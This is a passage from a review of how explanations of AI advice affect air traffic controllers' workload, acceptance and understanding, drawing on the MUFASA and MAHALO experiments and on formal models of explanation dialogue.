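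Sanneman and colleagues tested the connection with people in two tasks, finding a route across a grid and collecting coloured samples. They explained a software agent's goals at different levels of simplification. In both tasks, people reported higher workload when the explanations were more complex. They also scored worse on one measure of understanding when the explanations distorted the agent's goals more. This link appeared on a second measure only in the grid task. The sample task needed more complicated pictures, so a well-chosen simplification can still fail if the display is hard to read.

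The method also depends on someone having chosen the right Y. The controller can work out from "slow" which turn the software will advise, but she wants 9 miles. At 430 or 440 knots her usual 25 degrees is enough, while at 410 or 420 she needs 30. The software would call all four speeds "slow", so she can't tell from the word which turn she needs. A short explanation has to keep the information that the operator's own question requires, and an operator who works to a different standard from the software may need the exact speed.

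Short explanations also seem to help least when operators most need help. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed faults on a spacecraft with an AI's help. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations especially improved their performance in those cases. Explanations of a fixed length will therefore be too long for routine advice or too short for doubtful advice.

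### Explanations on request

A designer can show a brief reason, or none, and let the operator open the full explanation. One proposed display for controllers works this way, but it is still untested.

By the formula, such a design relies on the controller asking for explanations when the advice is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the system gives 1,000 advisories, 50 of them wrong. If she read a 20-second explanation every time, she would lose an average of 1.0 unit per advisory, or 1,000 in total. If she instead asks only when something looks odd, suppose she asks 100 times and 30 of those advisories are wrong. The chance of an error is then 0.3, so each reading gains 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 units and loses 3. That is a net gain of 9 per reading, or 900 in total, with the same explanations.

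If her suspicions were no better than chance, only five of those 100 advisories would be wrong, and she would lose a unit on each request. The design works only if she can sometimes sense bad advice before she reads anything. People seem to have some ability to do this. In the experiment with persuasive explanations, participants followed correct predictions more than incorrect ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone.

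Even in the favourable case, 20 wrong advisories look fine to the controller, so she never asks about them. The headwind case is one of these. If she expects 480 knots, a 15-degree turn that leaves 6.6 miles looks unambitious but safe, and nothing prompts her to open the explanation. Operators don't request explanations for errors they don't suspect, so the system has to show some facts without being asked. EASA's concept paper calls for one kind, an indication of how confident the system is in its output. But a system with no wind data may report high confidence in a wrong advisory, and then only the speed it has assumed would alert her.

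Busy controllers may not ask at all, and a designer who sees few requests may wrongly conclude that nobody needs the explanation.

### Explanations that adapt

The system could decide which explanation the operator sees. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose estimating an operator's workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and changing the explanation accordingly. An operator under high workload would get a short summary, and one under stress would get calming explanations early. If the AI's behaviour was hard to predict, the operator would get reasons for its actions.

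Fernando and colleagues have not tested this conceptual framework. They cite the Minecraft experiment in support of tailoring explanations, but that experiment compared only fixed displays. It does suggest that novices and experts need different explanations, but a system could use personnel files to tell the two groups apart, without measuring brain activity.

The proposed rules can also conflict. A sudden storm makes a controller busy. It also makes the software harder to predict, because she may not know which routes it treats as closed. The software should then give a short summary under the workload rule, but reasons under the predictability rule. The formula suggests that workload alone is a poor guide here. If the storm makes each second of her time three times as valuable and the advice three times as likely to be wrong, the longest explanation worth reading still takes 13 seconds.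 A system that responded only to workload would cut the explanation to 4 seconds when the advice was least reliable.

Swaroop and colleagues studied adapting the assistance to the person and the problem instead. They divided participants by how often they followed flawed advice. This tendency was fairly stable, since behaviour in the first half of the session predicted behaviour in the second. Among hurried participants who received a mixture of assistance, the more compliant group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The less compliant group did about equally well either way and was faster when the advice came first.

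A system could use this pattern by making only some people answer first, and only on hard problems. But Swaroop and colleagues found the pattern by exploring their data after the experiment, and nobody has yet used it to choose assistance for a new group of people. The pattern also concerns when the advice appears, not how much explanation comes with it. To apply it to an individual controller, the system would have to record how often she accepts bad advice, and she and her union might object to that.

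### Before the shift and after it

Moving explanations to training removes most of the time pressure. At 0.15 units a second, a ten-minute lesson on how the software chooses its turns would use up 90 units if the controller took it during a shift, and presumably far fewer in a classroom. If the lesson raises her unaided chance of catching a wrong advisory by 5 percentage points, that one lesson saves 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 250 units over the next 1,000 advisories.

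This may be why the Spanish users in the TAPAS project rarely returned to explanations once they understood how a system worked. An operator who has learned the software's rules can spot more of its errors unaided, so reading an explanation adds less.

It is uncertain how well controllers would apply the lesson during a busy shift. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute periods with and without a timer. People who began without a timer worked slowly at first, but after one timed period they kept working fast even when the timer was gone. Five minutes of careful practice is much less than real training, but the result suggests that people can lose careful habits quickly, and that instructors who want controllers to question the software under pressure should have them practise it under pressure.

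Debriefing after a shift also avoids taking up the controller's time before a deadline, and the explanation can cover a case she remembers. If she refused the 15-degree turn and later learns that the software had no report of the headwind, she knows something about when to distrust it. EASA's post-operations explainability mostly serves investigators and engineers, but the same records could help her. No experiment discussed here measured whether such debriefings improve later decisions.

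A controller can learn in training that the software ignores wind, turns aircraft in 5-degree steps and aims for 5 miles. But she has to find out during the shift that the northbound aircraft is making 430 knots, which takes about a second to read.

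## When the operator understands the advice and disagrees

A controller may have the wind report, know how the software chooses its turns and have time to check its figures, and still prefer a 25-degree turn to the 15 degrees it recommends. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, a paper on trainee controllers, distinguishes between operators who reject automation because they cannot tell what it is doing and why, and those who reject it because they would solve the problem differently. An explanation can clear up the confusion, but it may also make the disagreement easier to see.

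### Controllers' own solutions, disguised as advice

Westin divides strategic conformance, the match between the system's methods and the operator's, into the solution and the reasoning behind it. Operators usually see only the solution and guess the reasoning. If the software advises a 25-degree turn, the controller will probably assume that it selected the angle to leave plenty of room, as she would, although it may simply have looked up a standard turn. So if the advice matches her own solution, she may accept it without an explanation, even when her guess about the reasoning is wrong.

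Controllers can disagree with software, and with each other, in many ways. When two aircraft cross at a right angle, international right-of-way rules require the one with the other on its right to give way, which in the example is the eastbound aircraft. According to Westin, controllers often disregard this rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because the conflict then needs little further monitoring. Others turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. An algorithm that minimizes extra distance may choose none of these solutions.

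To test whether matching a controller's own solution affects acceptance of advice, researchers need advice that fits each controller, and no software could guarantee that. MUFASA, a European research project, therefore recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them to the same controllers as machine advice.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. Each of four basic scenarios came up four times, but the researchers rotated the airspace and renamed its entry and exit points so that the controllers would not notice the repetition. Two weeks later the same controllers handled the same conflicts with what they took to be an automated adviser. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest gave the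 solution of a colleague who had chosen a different aircraft, or a different type or direction of instruction. The controllers knew that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. In debriefings, they said they had not recognized their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories given | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
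| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance (p = 0.005) and overall response time (p = 0.007) were statistically significant, and controllers also agreed more with their own solutions. But they still refused 64 of them (61 according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page for the follow-up project), or 25%. Poor logic can hardly explain this, because the advice was safe and each controller had chosen it a few weeks earlier. The refusals also don't look like a reflex against machines, since controllers took about two seconds longer to reject advice than to accept it.

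### Why controllers refused themselves

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined three possible causes: controllers may be inconsistent, they may distrust the source of the advice, or the display may not show them enough. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees. The researchers used a right-angle crossing because it has no obvious best solution, and again had each controller resolve it four times by hand.

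The controllers' measured consistency depended on how the researchers classified their solutions. Seven of the 14 controllers usually sent the first aircraft they instructed behind the other, four usually sent it in front, and three did each equally often. When the solutions were classified by aircraft instead, seven controllers usually had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. Asked in a questionnaire how they would prefer to solve this conflict, none of the 14 chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. An adviser based on the controllers' stated preferences would therefore have differed from one based on their observed behaviour.

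Westin also went back to the manual solutions from MUFASA, counting controllers as consistent in a scenario if they used the same pattern at least three times out of four. Based on the instructions they gave, only two of the 16 controllers were consistent in all four scenarios. They were more consistent about which aircraft should pass ahead, with all 16 consistent in one scenario and 15 in another, but only seven in a third.

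Inconsistency is therefore a plausible cause, but a rough calculation suggests that controllers would have to be very inconsistent for it to explain every refusal. Controllers refused 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Suppose they refused their own at the same rate when they had changed their minds, and never otherwise. They would then need to have changed their minds in about 58% of cases to produce a refusal rate of 25%. Someone choosing at random between two solutions would change only half the time. So either controllers regularly used at least three solutions, or something else contributed. Using three or more is possible, since Westin counted between 19 and 32 different solutions to each conflict across the whole group.

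Only the five experienced controllers took part in the test of source bias, in which advice was labelled as coming from either another controller or automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected matched the controller's own style and was labelled as coming from automation. Afterwards they rated the human adviser's solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although both advisers had given the same solutions. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant reported having "no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

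The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed which combinations of heading and speed were safe, which also made it easier to see where the conflicting aircraft was. Trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but said it helped them understand the reason for the advice. They accepted the same share of advisories with both versions. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of the 18 in someone else's, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

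Westin and colleagues point out that the fuller display gave a better picture of the traffic but did not explain why the tool proposed one solution over another. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations. They conclude that inconsistency could have caused the refusals in MUFASA. They lack the evidence to attribute them to the source or the display, but with groups of five and nine, they could not rule either out. The advice also differed from MUFASA's because the researchers based it on each controller's usual pattern instead of replaying exact solutions.

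### Matching advice and explained advice together

MAHALO, a later European project, compared software that solves problems the controller's way with software that shows what its solutions are meant to achieve. The main report is *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues. They recruited 34 controllers and excluded two because of errors in their data. Of the remaining 32, 18 worked in Italy and had an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 worked in Sweden and had an average of 16.5.

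Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised a heading change for one conflict in each run. The advice came from one of three sources:

- **Personal** advice followed the individual controller's own earlier solutions.
- **Group** advice came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the solutions of many controllers.
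- **Optimized** advice came from an algorithm that ignored preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The display also had three levels. The first showed only a line for the advised heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added text stating the separation the advice aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios, A and B.

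Controllers had a graded set of responses rather than a single button for refusal. The last column applies each response to the crossing example, where the advice is to turn the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees right.

| Response | What the controller keeps and alters | Crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Issues the advice as it stands | 15 degrees right |
| Nudge | Keeps the aircraft and direction, alters the angle | 25 degrees right |
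| Adjust | Keeps the aircraft, turns it the other way | A left turn |
| Change | Keeps the aircraft, alters its level instead | A climb |
| Reject | Drops the advice and may instruct the other aircraft | Turn the northbound aircraft |

The controller who wants 25 degrees would count as refusing the advisory in MUFASA. In MAHALO she counts as nudging it, a much milder disagreement in which she accepts the choice of aircraft and the direction of turn and objects only to the margin. Some of MUFASA's refusals may have been of this kind. The MAHALO scale was also limited, because only the Swedish controllers could reject advice outright. An Italian controller who wanted to move the other aircraft had no way to do it.

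The simulation paused after each response, and controllers rated their agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 6, how closely the advice resembled their own solution and how well they understood why the system had suggested it. The study therefore measured agreement, acceptance and understanding separately, though controllers again estimated their own understanding.

Results for agreement differed from one simulation to the next.

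| Simulation | Separation the optimized advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 miles | Optimized above personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimized above group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimized |

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected greater transparency to improve controllers' responses, but the data tended in the opposite direction. In Italy's scenario B, transparency interacted with the source of the advice (p = 0.011). As the display showed more information, agreement rose for group advice and fell for personal and optimized advice.

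### The number that revealed the disagreement

Westin and colleagues trace these reactions to the intended separation. When the display shows only a heading, the controller in the crossing example sees a right turn that takes the eastbound aircraft behind the other, much as she would have done. Once the text gives the target separation as 6.6 miles, she knows it is 2.4 miles less than she wants. The same text reassures a colleague who normally leaves 7 miles. If equal numbers of controllers shift in each direction, the average does not change, and the explanation appears to have had no effect.

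To check this, the researchers measured how much separation each controller had left in the manual runs. They then split the controllers at each site into two groups, one with habits closer to the target of the optimized advice and one with habits farther from it. In Italy's scenario B, with the text displayed, the closer group typically did not change the planned separation, while the farther group changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. The closer group was also more willing to take the advice (p = 0.014).

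In Scenario A in Italy, when controllers saw only the heading, the farther group agreed with the optimized advice more than the closer group did (p = 0.031). When they also saw the text, the order reversed, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.094). Some controllers may have become less willing to accept the advice once they learned its purpose.

The advice sometimes left more room than operators wanted. In Sweden, the optimized advice aimed for more than 10 miles, and both groups reduced that distance in scenario B. With the text displayed, the farther group changed the distance by a median of 3.2 miles and the closer group by 1.1 miles.

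This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers divided the controllers into groups after noticing that their margins fell into two clusters. With seven measures, two scenarios at each of two sites, and three displays, there are 84 possible comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, 10 of which favour the closer group. The overall pattern is probably not due to chance, although any single result could be.

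Low ratings of understanding may also reflect disagreement. In Italy's scenario A, the closer group said it understood the optimized advice better than the farther group did, when both had the text in front of them (p = 0.031). A statement that the system is aiming for 6.6 miles is no harder to follow for someone who prefers 9, so controllers may have been reluctant to say they understood "why" when the reason seemed wrong to them. If so, a designer who responds to low scores by explaining more will make the disagreement clearer.

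Whether lower agreement is a failure depends on the quality of the advice. CORDIS's account of MAHALO describes a hypothetical case in which the automation works badly. Showing how it works should then lower acceptance, which would be a good result. Westin and colleagues agree, and add that for conflicts like these, the best solution depends partly on the user. They therefore argue that transparency should generally aim to help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, rather than to win acceptance. This is close to the idea of appropriate reliance.

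### Personalized advice as a remedy

If controllers object to a margin that differs from their own, the software could use theirs. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws guidelines from MAHALO and its predecessor, MUFASA. It concludes that controllers are more likely to accept a system that adapts to them, and argues that such a system has less need to explain itself. MUFASA's results support the claim about acceptance fairly well. MAHALO's results support it in Sweden but contradict it in scenario A in Italy, where experienced controllers preferred advice that took no account of them.

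That contradiction may have more to do with the personal models than with personalization. Each model was based on six solutions to the conflict, far too few for the neural network to learn from, so the researchers studied each controller's solutions and built the personal models by hand. A few controllers had solved a conflict the same way every time, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation. In Italy's scenario A, with only the heading on display, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimized advice (p = 0.005). The advice did not seem personal to them, so in turning it down they may not have been rejecting personalization.

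The optimized advice also differed between the sites. In Italy it came 20 seconds into a scenario and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees with a separation of 6 to 8 miles, much like the advisory in the crossing example. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for a separation of over 10 miles. A controller might prefer the Italian version because it came early, because the turn was small, or because the two groups of controllers differed in some way, and MAHALO cannot separate these explanations.

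More data might produce stable models, at least for controllers with stable habits. It is harder to answer the objection that advice which copies the operator cannot correct her. Westin lists this among the arguments against basing automation on controllers' strategies, since the automation will make the same mistakes they do. If the controller who is content with 5 miles has not heard about the headwind, a perfect copy of her will advise 15 degrees, and she will agree at once, although the turn is too small. Software that accounts for the wind will advise 20, which will puzzle her and give her a reason to check the northbound aircraft's speed.

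MUFASA could not measure this loss, because every advisory in it was safe. The faster responses it recorded could be a benefit if controllers were quickly recognizing good solutions, or a danger if they were checking familiar ones less carefully. Westin warns that matching a controller's style can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs, and considers this an ethical problem for designers. Cocchioni and colleagues write that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is "doing the right thing", but in the headwind case the controller cannot tell that the system is doing the wrong thing.

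Personalized advice can also make teamwork harder. Controllers hand traffic over to each other and need to understand what a colleague has been doing. Training and procedures make their methods more alike, and software that preserved each person's habits would work against that.

One proposal from the 2015 follow-up is to start with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions and reduce the match as trust grows, until the software can teach controllers better solutions. This would help keep a new tool in use through its first months. But the controller would have learned to trust the tool while its advice matched her own solutions, and that is no evidence that its advice is good when it differs from them.

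A more promising compromise is to personalize only the preference. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers tune an otherwise optimized system, and they regard the separation margin as the best candidate. In the crossing example, the controller would set her margin to 9 miles and the software would advise 25 degrees. The software would still calculate from its own data, so if a headwind held the northbound aircraft to 410 knots, the advice would change to 30 degrees, and she would learn from the difference. Any remaining disagreements would be about facts rather than taste. However, an overcautious controller would never have to defend her 9 miles, so her unit might want to limit the setting.

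### Explaining why the advice is better

The other remedy is to keep the advice and argue for it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that future systems look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain why their solution is better when they depart from those preferences. The ARTIMATION experts, who were reluctant to accept solutions other than their own, had asked for much the same thing. MAHALO did not test such explanations. Even its most detailed display showed only the intended separation and nothing about the controller's own plan.

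Such an explanation has to compare two plans on measures the controller cares about. In the crossing example, suppose the eastbound aircraft flies 36 miles on its new heading and then returns to its original track at the same angle.

| | Software's 15-degree turn | Controller's 25-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance flown | 2.5 miles | 6.7 miles |
| Closest approach at 480 knots | 6.6 miles | 11.0 miles |
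| Closest approach if the northbound aircraft makes only 430 knots | 4.5 miles | 9.3 miles |

Her plan adds a little over 4 miles to the eastbound aircraft's route, about half a minute of flying. The explanation "the smallest turn that meets the minimum" did not include this figure. She might decide that half a minute is too much to add to every flight for a margin it rarely needs, or she might see the last row and be surer of her choice. A comparison that includes the rows favouring the operator's plan will sometimes show that her plan is better, and leaving those rows out would bias the comparison towards the software's plan.

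The method is hard to time. Cocchioni and colleagues advise giving controllers recommendations before they have decided what to do, but at that point they may have no plan to compare. The software could guess a controller's plan from her past behaviour, but MAHALO's personal models show how unreliable that would be, and she would gain little from an argument against a turn she never had in mind.

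The graded responses can avoid this problem. When the controller changes the advised turn from 15 degrees to 25, she tells the software her plan before she issues the instruction. The display could then add one line, "4 miles longer, 4 miles more separation", and leave the decision to her.

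## How formal models of explanation dialogue decide that an explanation has succeeded

When a controller changes the software's advised turn from 15 degrees to 25 and a display compares the two, the exchange is in effect a dialogue. Philosophers and computer scientists have written formal rules for such dialogues, setting out who may speak, what they may say next and when the dialogue ends. The rules differ on what makes an explanation successful, and some barely define it.

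### Walton's conditions

Walton treats an explanation as a conversation that succeeds when the explainer transfers understanding to the explainee. He lists eleven conditions for success.

Some of the conditions concern the conversation itself. The two parties must be cooperating, the explainee must ask something like a why-question, and both must already accept the statement she is asking about. Other conditions concern what each party knows. The explainer must know something the explainee doesn't, and must have a fair idea of what she already knows and how she expects things to go. An expert must also avoid language that a non-expert can't follow.

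The rest are the conditions for success. The explainer has to supply a chain of reasoning that ends in the statement in question. The explainee has to understand each premise and each step and, by the end, what she asked about. If only some of the eleven conditions hold, Walton calls the result an explanation attempt.

Nobody can see whether someone has understood an explanation, so Walton relies on commitments, an idea he takes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. A commitment is a statement that someone has publicly accepted during the conversation, unlike a belief, which is often private. Walton treats understanding in a similar way, as a position someone has taken in the conversation, because the feeling of having understood can be highly misleading. Controllers' ratings of their own understanding in the Toulouse and MAHALO experiments can be misleading for the same reason.

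### Permitted moves

Walton later turned the theory into a formal system called CE, with an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. As Arioua and Croitoru (2015) describe it in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, the explainer opens by asserting a statement, and the explainee asks for an explanation of it. The explainer then offers one or admits that it has none. If it offers one, the explainee can ask for more or acknowledge that she understands. The closing stage determines whether she actually understands.

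Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, give fuller rules for a system that allows both explanations and arguments. The most important ones here are these:

| Move | What must hold before it | What must come next |
|---|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Both parties accept the statement, and the person asking has no explanation of it | An explanation, or an admission that the explainer has none |
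| Explain | Both parties accept the statement, and only the explainer has an explanation of it | A positive or negative response |
| Challenge | The other party accepts the statement and the challenger does not | An argument for the statement, or its withdrawal |

Anyone who offers an explanation becomes committed to it. The explainee's positive response means only that she understands, so it does not commit her to anything.

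These rules apply Walton's distinction between explanation and argument. If a controller asks "Why 15 degrees?" to find out why the software advised that turn, she is requesting an explanation. If she is asking why the turn is right, she can only challenge the claim, and the software has to argue for it or withdraw it. When the question is ambiguous, Bex and Walton would have the system find out which she means.

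The rule that an explainee may request an explanation only if she doesn't already have one fits operators badly. Suppose a controller wrongly assumes that the software has looked up a standard turn for this crossing. She already has an explanation, so strictly speaking she can't ask for another, although she needs the correct one more than a colleague who knows he has none.

### The examination

An explainee who says she understands may be mistaken, or may just want to end the conversation. Walton's model therefore shifts to an examination dialogue, in which she has to show that she understands.

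In the crossing example, the software might ask the controller what turn it would have advised if its minimum had been 7 miles instead of 5. If she has understood, she will answer 20 degrees, because a 15-degree turn would leave only 6.6 miles and the software works in 5-degree steps. If she knows that it looks for the smallest safe turn but has missed the 5-degree steps, she will say about 16. Her answer shows whether she understands and, if not, what she has missed.

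In Bex and Walton's system, an examination can also test the explanation. An explainee who isn't satisfied keeps questioning the explainer, as a lawyer would a witness, until the account holds up or fails. In the headwind case, the controller might ask what speed the software has assumed for the northbound aircraft. It has assumed 480 knots, but she knows the aircraft is making 430, so the claim that a 15-degree turn will leave 6.6 miles fails.

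The two kinds of examination can give opposite results for the same explanation. This controller could pass the test of understanding by correctly predicting what the software would advise with a 7-mile minimum, while knowing that the software's account of the traffic is wrong.

Examinations take time, and some systems rely on a quicker signal. Walton describes EDGE, a program by Alison Cawsey that gave users a "what?" button to press when they were lost. The program then guessed at the cause of the confusion and tried to correct it. A button like this helps users who know they are confused, but it can't detect those who have misunderstood and are sure they understand.

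### A dialogue with a deadline

The table shows how these rules apply to an invented conversation. Both aircraft are flying at 480 knots, and the controller accepts the legal minimum but doesn't know about the 5-degree steps. The timings are also invented, except for the 67-second limit for starting the 15-degree turn.

| Seconds | Move | Content | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim | The software advises 15 degrees right | A claim opens the dialogue |
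| 8 | Concession and request | The controller accepts that this is the advice and asks for the reason | Both now accept the statement, and she has no explanation of it |
| 14 | Explanation | This is the smallest turn that meets the minimum, and it leaves 6.6 miles | The software must explain or admit that it can't |
| 32 | Negative response and new request | She accepts the figure of 6.6 miles but asks why the smallest turn leaves more than 5 | She has to respond, and both accept the figure |
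| 50 | Explanation | The software tries only 5-degree steps, and 10 degrees would leave 4.4 miles | It has this information and she does not |
| **67** | **Deadline** | **Last moment to start the 15-degree turn** | |
| 75 | Positive response | She says that she understands | Every explanation needs a response |
| 85 | Examination | She says that a 7-mile minimum would have led to 20 degrees | The shift tests her positive response |

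If the controller breaks off at 67 seconds to give the pilot the instruction, she has accepted the advisory. Under Walton's conditions, though, the explanation is still only an attempt, neither successful nor failed, because nothing in the conversation shows whether she understood it. She may have understood the explanation at 60 seconds, but the record would look the same if it had baffled her. Bex and Walton's rules require a positive or negative response to every explanation and include no move for someone who has run out of time.

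She could instead finish the conversation first. By 85 seconds, a 15-degree turn would leave only 4.6 miles and the software's rule would call for 20 degrees, so she would have passed an examination on outdated advice.

### A list of what the explainee does not understand

CE keeps no record of what the explainee has understood so far. Arioua and Croitoru add two lists, called stores, and let the parties return to earlier points in the conversation. The explainer's store holds every statement it has asserted or used in an explanation, which makes contradictions easy to find. The explainee's store holds what she does not yet understand. A statement is added when she asks about it and removed when she responds positively. The explanation has succeeded if her store is empty at the end of the conversation. Arioua and Croitoru admit that an empty store can't prove she has understood, but they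 offer it as one way to measure success.

At 67 seconds in the conversation above, the controller's list contains two items, the 15-degree advice and the 6.6 miles, so if the explanation ends there, it is unsuccessful under this definition. That is a harsher verdict than Walton's.

The list also prevents circular explanations, because the explainer may not use anything on it to explain something else. The software can't tell the controller that the turn leaves 6.6 miles because it is a 15-degree turn, since she is still asking about the 15 degrees. Bex and Walton are more tolerant of circular explanations because some natural processes are circular, such as a diabetic's weight, insulin and appetite each increasing the next, and an accurate explanation of such a process has to be circular too.

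Under this definition, an explanation can count as a success even if the controller hasn't read it, because the list starts empty and stays empty if she never asks anything. She also can't respond positively to an explanation and later say that she didn't understand it. Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that this rule may be too restrictive, because people can believe they understand something when they don't.

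Their system also lets the two parties stop and argue about part of an explanation. In their example, an explainer mentions the age of the Earth while telling someone why coal is black, and the explainee may find that age implausible. The two then switch to an argument, in which she can ask for reasons, offer counterarguments or concede, and they return to the explanation afterwards. If the explainer wins, the disputed statement comes off her list. If it loses, the statement stays on the list, and if the conversation then ends, the explanation counts as unsuccessful.

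This confuses understanding with agreement. Suppose the controller asks about the software's assumption of 480 knots, disputes it and wins the argument by citing the pilot's report of a headwind. She now understands the software's advice better, but "480 knots" stays on her list of things she does not understand. If she had given up the argument to get back to her traffic, "480 knots" would have come off the list.

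Arioua and Croitoru prove that an explanation dialogue must end if each statement has a finite number of explanations and each explanation has a finite number of parts. The proof relies on rules that prevent the parties from repeating themselves or taking back a positive response. The dialogue may still be long, because the number of moves can grow exponentially with the length of the longest chain of explanations. Suppose each explanation contains three statements that puzzle the controller, and she asks about each one until she has gone through three levels of requests. She will make 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 requests. At ten seconds for each request and its answer, that takes 130 seconds, almost twice as long as she has.

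An explanation dialogue can end without succeeding. In the worst case that Arioua and Croitoru consider, the explainee asks about everything, receives an explanation each time and understands none of them. Their proof does not cover dialogues that switch to argument, which they leave for later work.

### A protocol from recorded conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that models like Walton's are idealized and that nobody has checked them against data. They began with transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question sessions on Reddit, and hearings of a supreme court. They labelled each part of the dialogues by hand, for example as a why-question or a counterargument, and built a protocol from the sequences they found.

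In these conversations, people moved from explanation to argument and back, sometimes more than once. Explainers could also reply to a question with one of their own before explaining. In the crossing example, if the controller asks "Why 15 degrees?", the software could first ask whether she means 15 rather than 10 or 15 rather than 25, to avoid giving her the wrong answer and wasting her time.

The protocol allows a dialogue to end either after the explainee acknowledges an explanation or straight after the explanation, without a response. By this standard, the conversation that stopped at 67 seconds is complete. Madumal and colleagues leave out commitments because they could not observe them in the transcripts, so the protocol has no public record from which to judge whether the explainee understood.

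To check the protocol, they collected another 101 dialogues from 14 people who talked to an agent in a laboratory simulation, and the protocol matched these dialogues closely. This is good evidence of how people conduct explanations, and designers could use it to make software less awkward to talk to. But an explainee can go through every stage of a normal conversation and still be confused at the end, so the match isn't evidence that the explanations worked.

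### Understanding without agreement

Model reconciliation usually gives the person a single explanation. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, by Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, turns it into a dialogue. In their system, DR-Arg, neither party can see what the other knows, and they find out where they differ by talking.

DR-Arg has four moves. The explainee opens with a query, and the software supports its decision with an argument drawn from its own knowledge. Either party can refute what the other has said. When a party has nothing left to add, it makes the move "understand". Vasileiou and colleagues chose that word over "agree" because the dialogue is meant to help the explainee understand the software's reasons for the decision, even if she still thinks the decision is wrong.

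Their definition of success reflects this. KBₑ stands for the explainee's picture of what the software knows, which may be empty at the start, and φ is the decision. The aim is to reach a point where:

KBₑ ⊨ φ

The decision must follow from her picture of the software's knowledge, and she need not believe that this knowledge is correct.

In a variant of the headwind case, the controller assumes that the software also has the wind report. The 15-degree advisory makes no sense to her, because at 430 knots it would leave 4.5 miles. She queries it, and the software supports it with its rule and a speed of 480 knots. She refutes the speed with the pilot's report, and the software responds with the 480 knots given in the flight plan. She now knows that the software doesn't have the wind report. The advisory follows from the information the software has, so she can say that she understands it, but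 she turns the aircraft 20 degrees instead.

DR-Arg lets her understand the advice without accepting the 480-knot figure, unlike the original form of model reconciliation and the logic of Luo and colleagues.

DR-Arg helps the controller more than it helps the software. Each move goes into a public record, like a chat log, but the rules don't require the software to change its advice after she tells it about the headwind, so a designer would have to add that requirement.

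The dialogue ends when the explainee makes the "understand" move, which the rules allow only when she has no further queries or counterarguments. The controller at 67 seconds has not made it, so her dialogue is unfinished, although her picture of the software may already be good enough for the 15 degrees to follow from it. A busy controller can also end the dialogue too early, by breaking the rules and pressing "understand" while she still has questions.

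### Evidence that dialogue helps

People who explain things to each other in written conversation do not reliably succeed. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) collected 399 dialogues from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Hired annotators scored each dialogue from 1 (the explainee showed no understanding) to 5 (the explainee clearly understood and was satisfied). Of the dialogues, 24.8% scored 1 and 25.3% scored 5.

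These figures can't show how often explanations fail in general. The researchers used only dialogues of at least six turns from the most heavily discussed threads, so they excluded anyone who understood the first answer and left. They also had no comparison group that read an explanation without being able to reply.

Explainers in the corpus rarely apply anything like Walton's test. Of the 3,457 turns that Alshomary and colleagues counted, only 17 (0.5%) included a check by the explainer on whether the explainee had understood, compared with 3.6% in an earlier collection of dialogues with expert explainers. More than half of the 17 checks came in dialogues with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that explainers may have made these checks only after their explanations had gone badly, in which case the checks did not cause the failure.

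Longer conversations were not clearly better. In 14 dialogues, the explainee asked and the explainer informed three times in a row, and 12 of these scored 4 or 5. Six dialogues had a fourth such round, and none scored above 3. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, but it may also be that people who keep asking are the ones who still don't understand.

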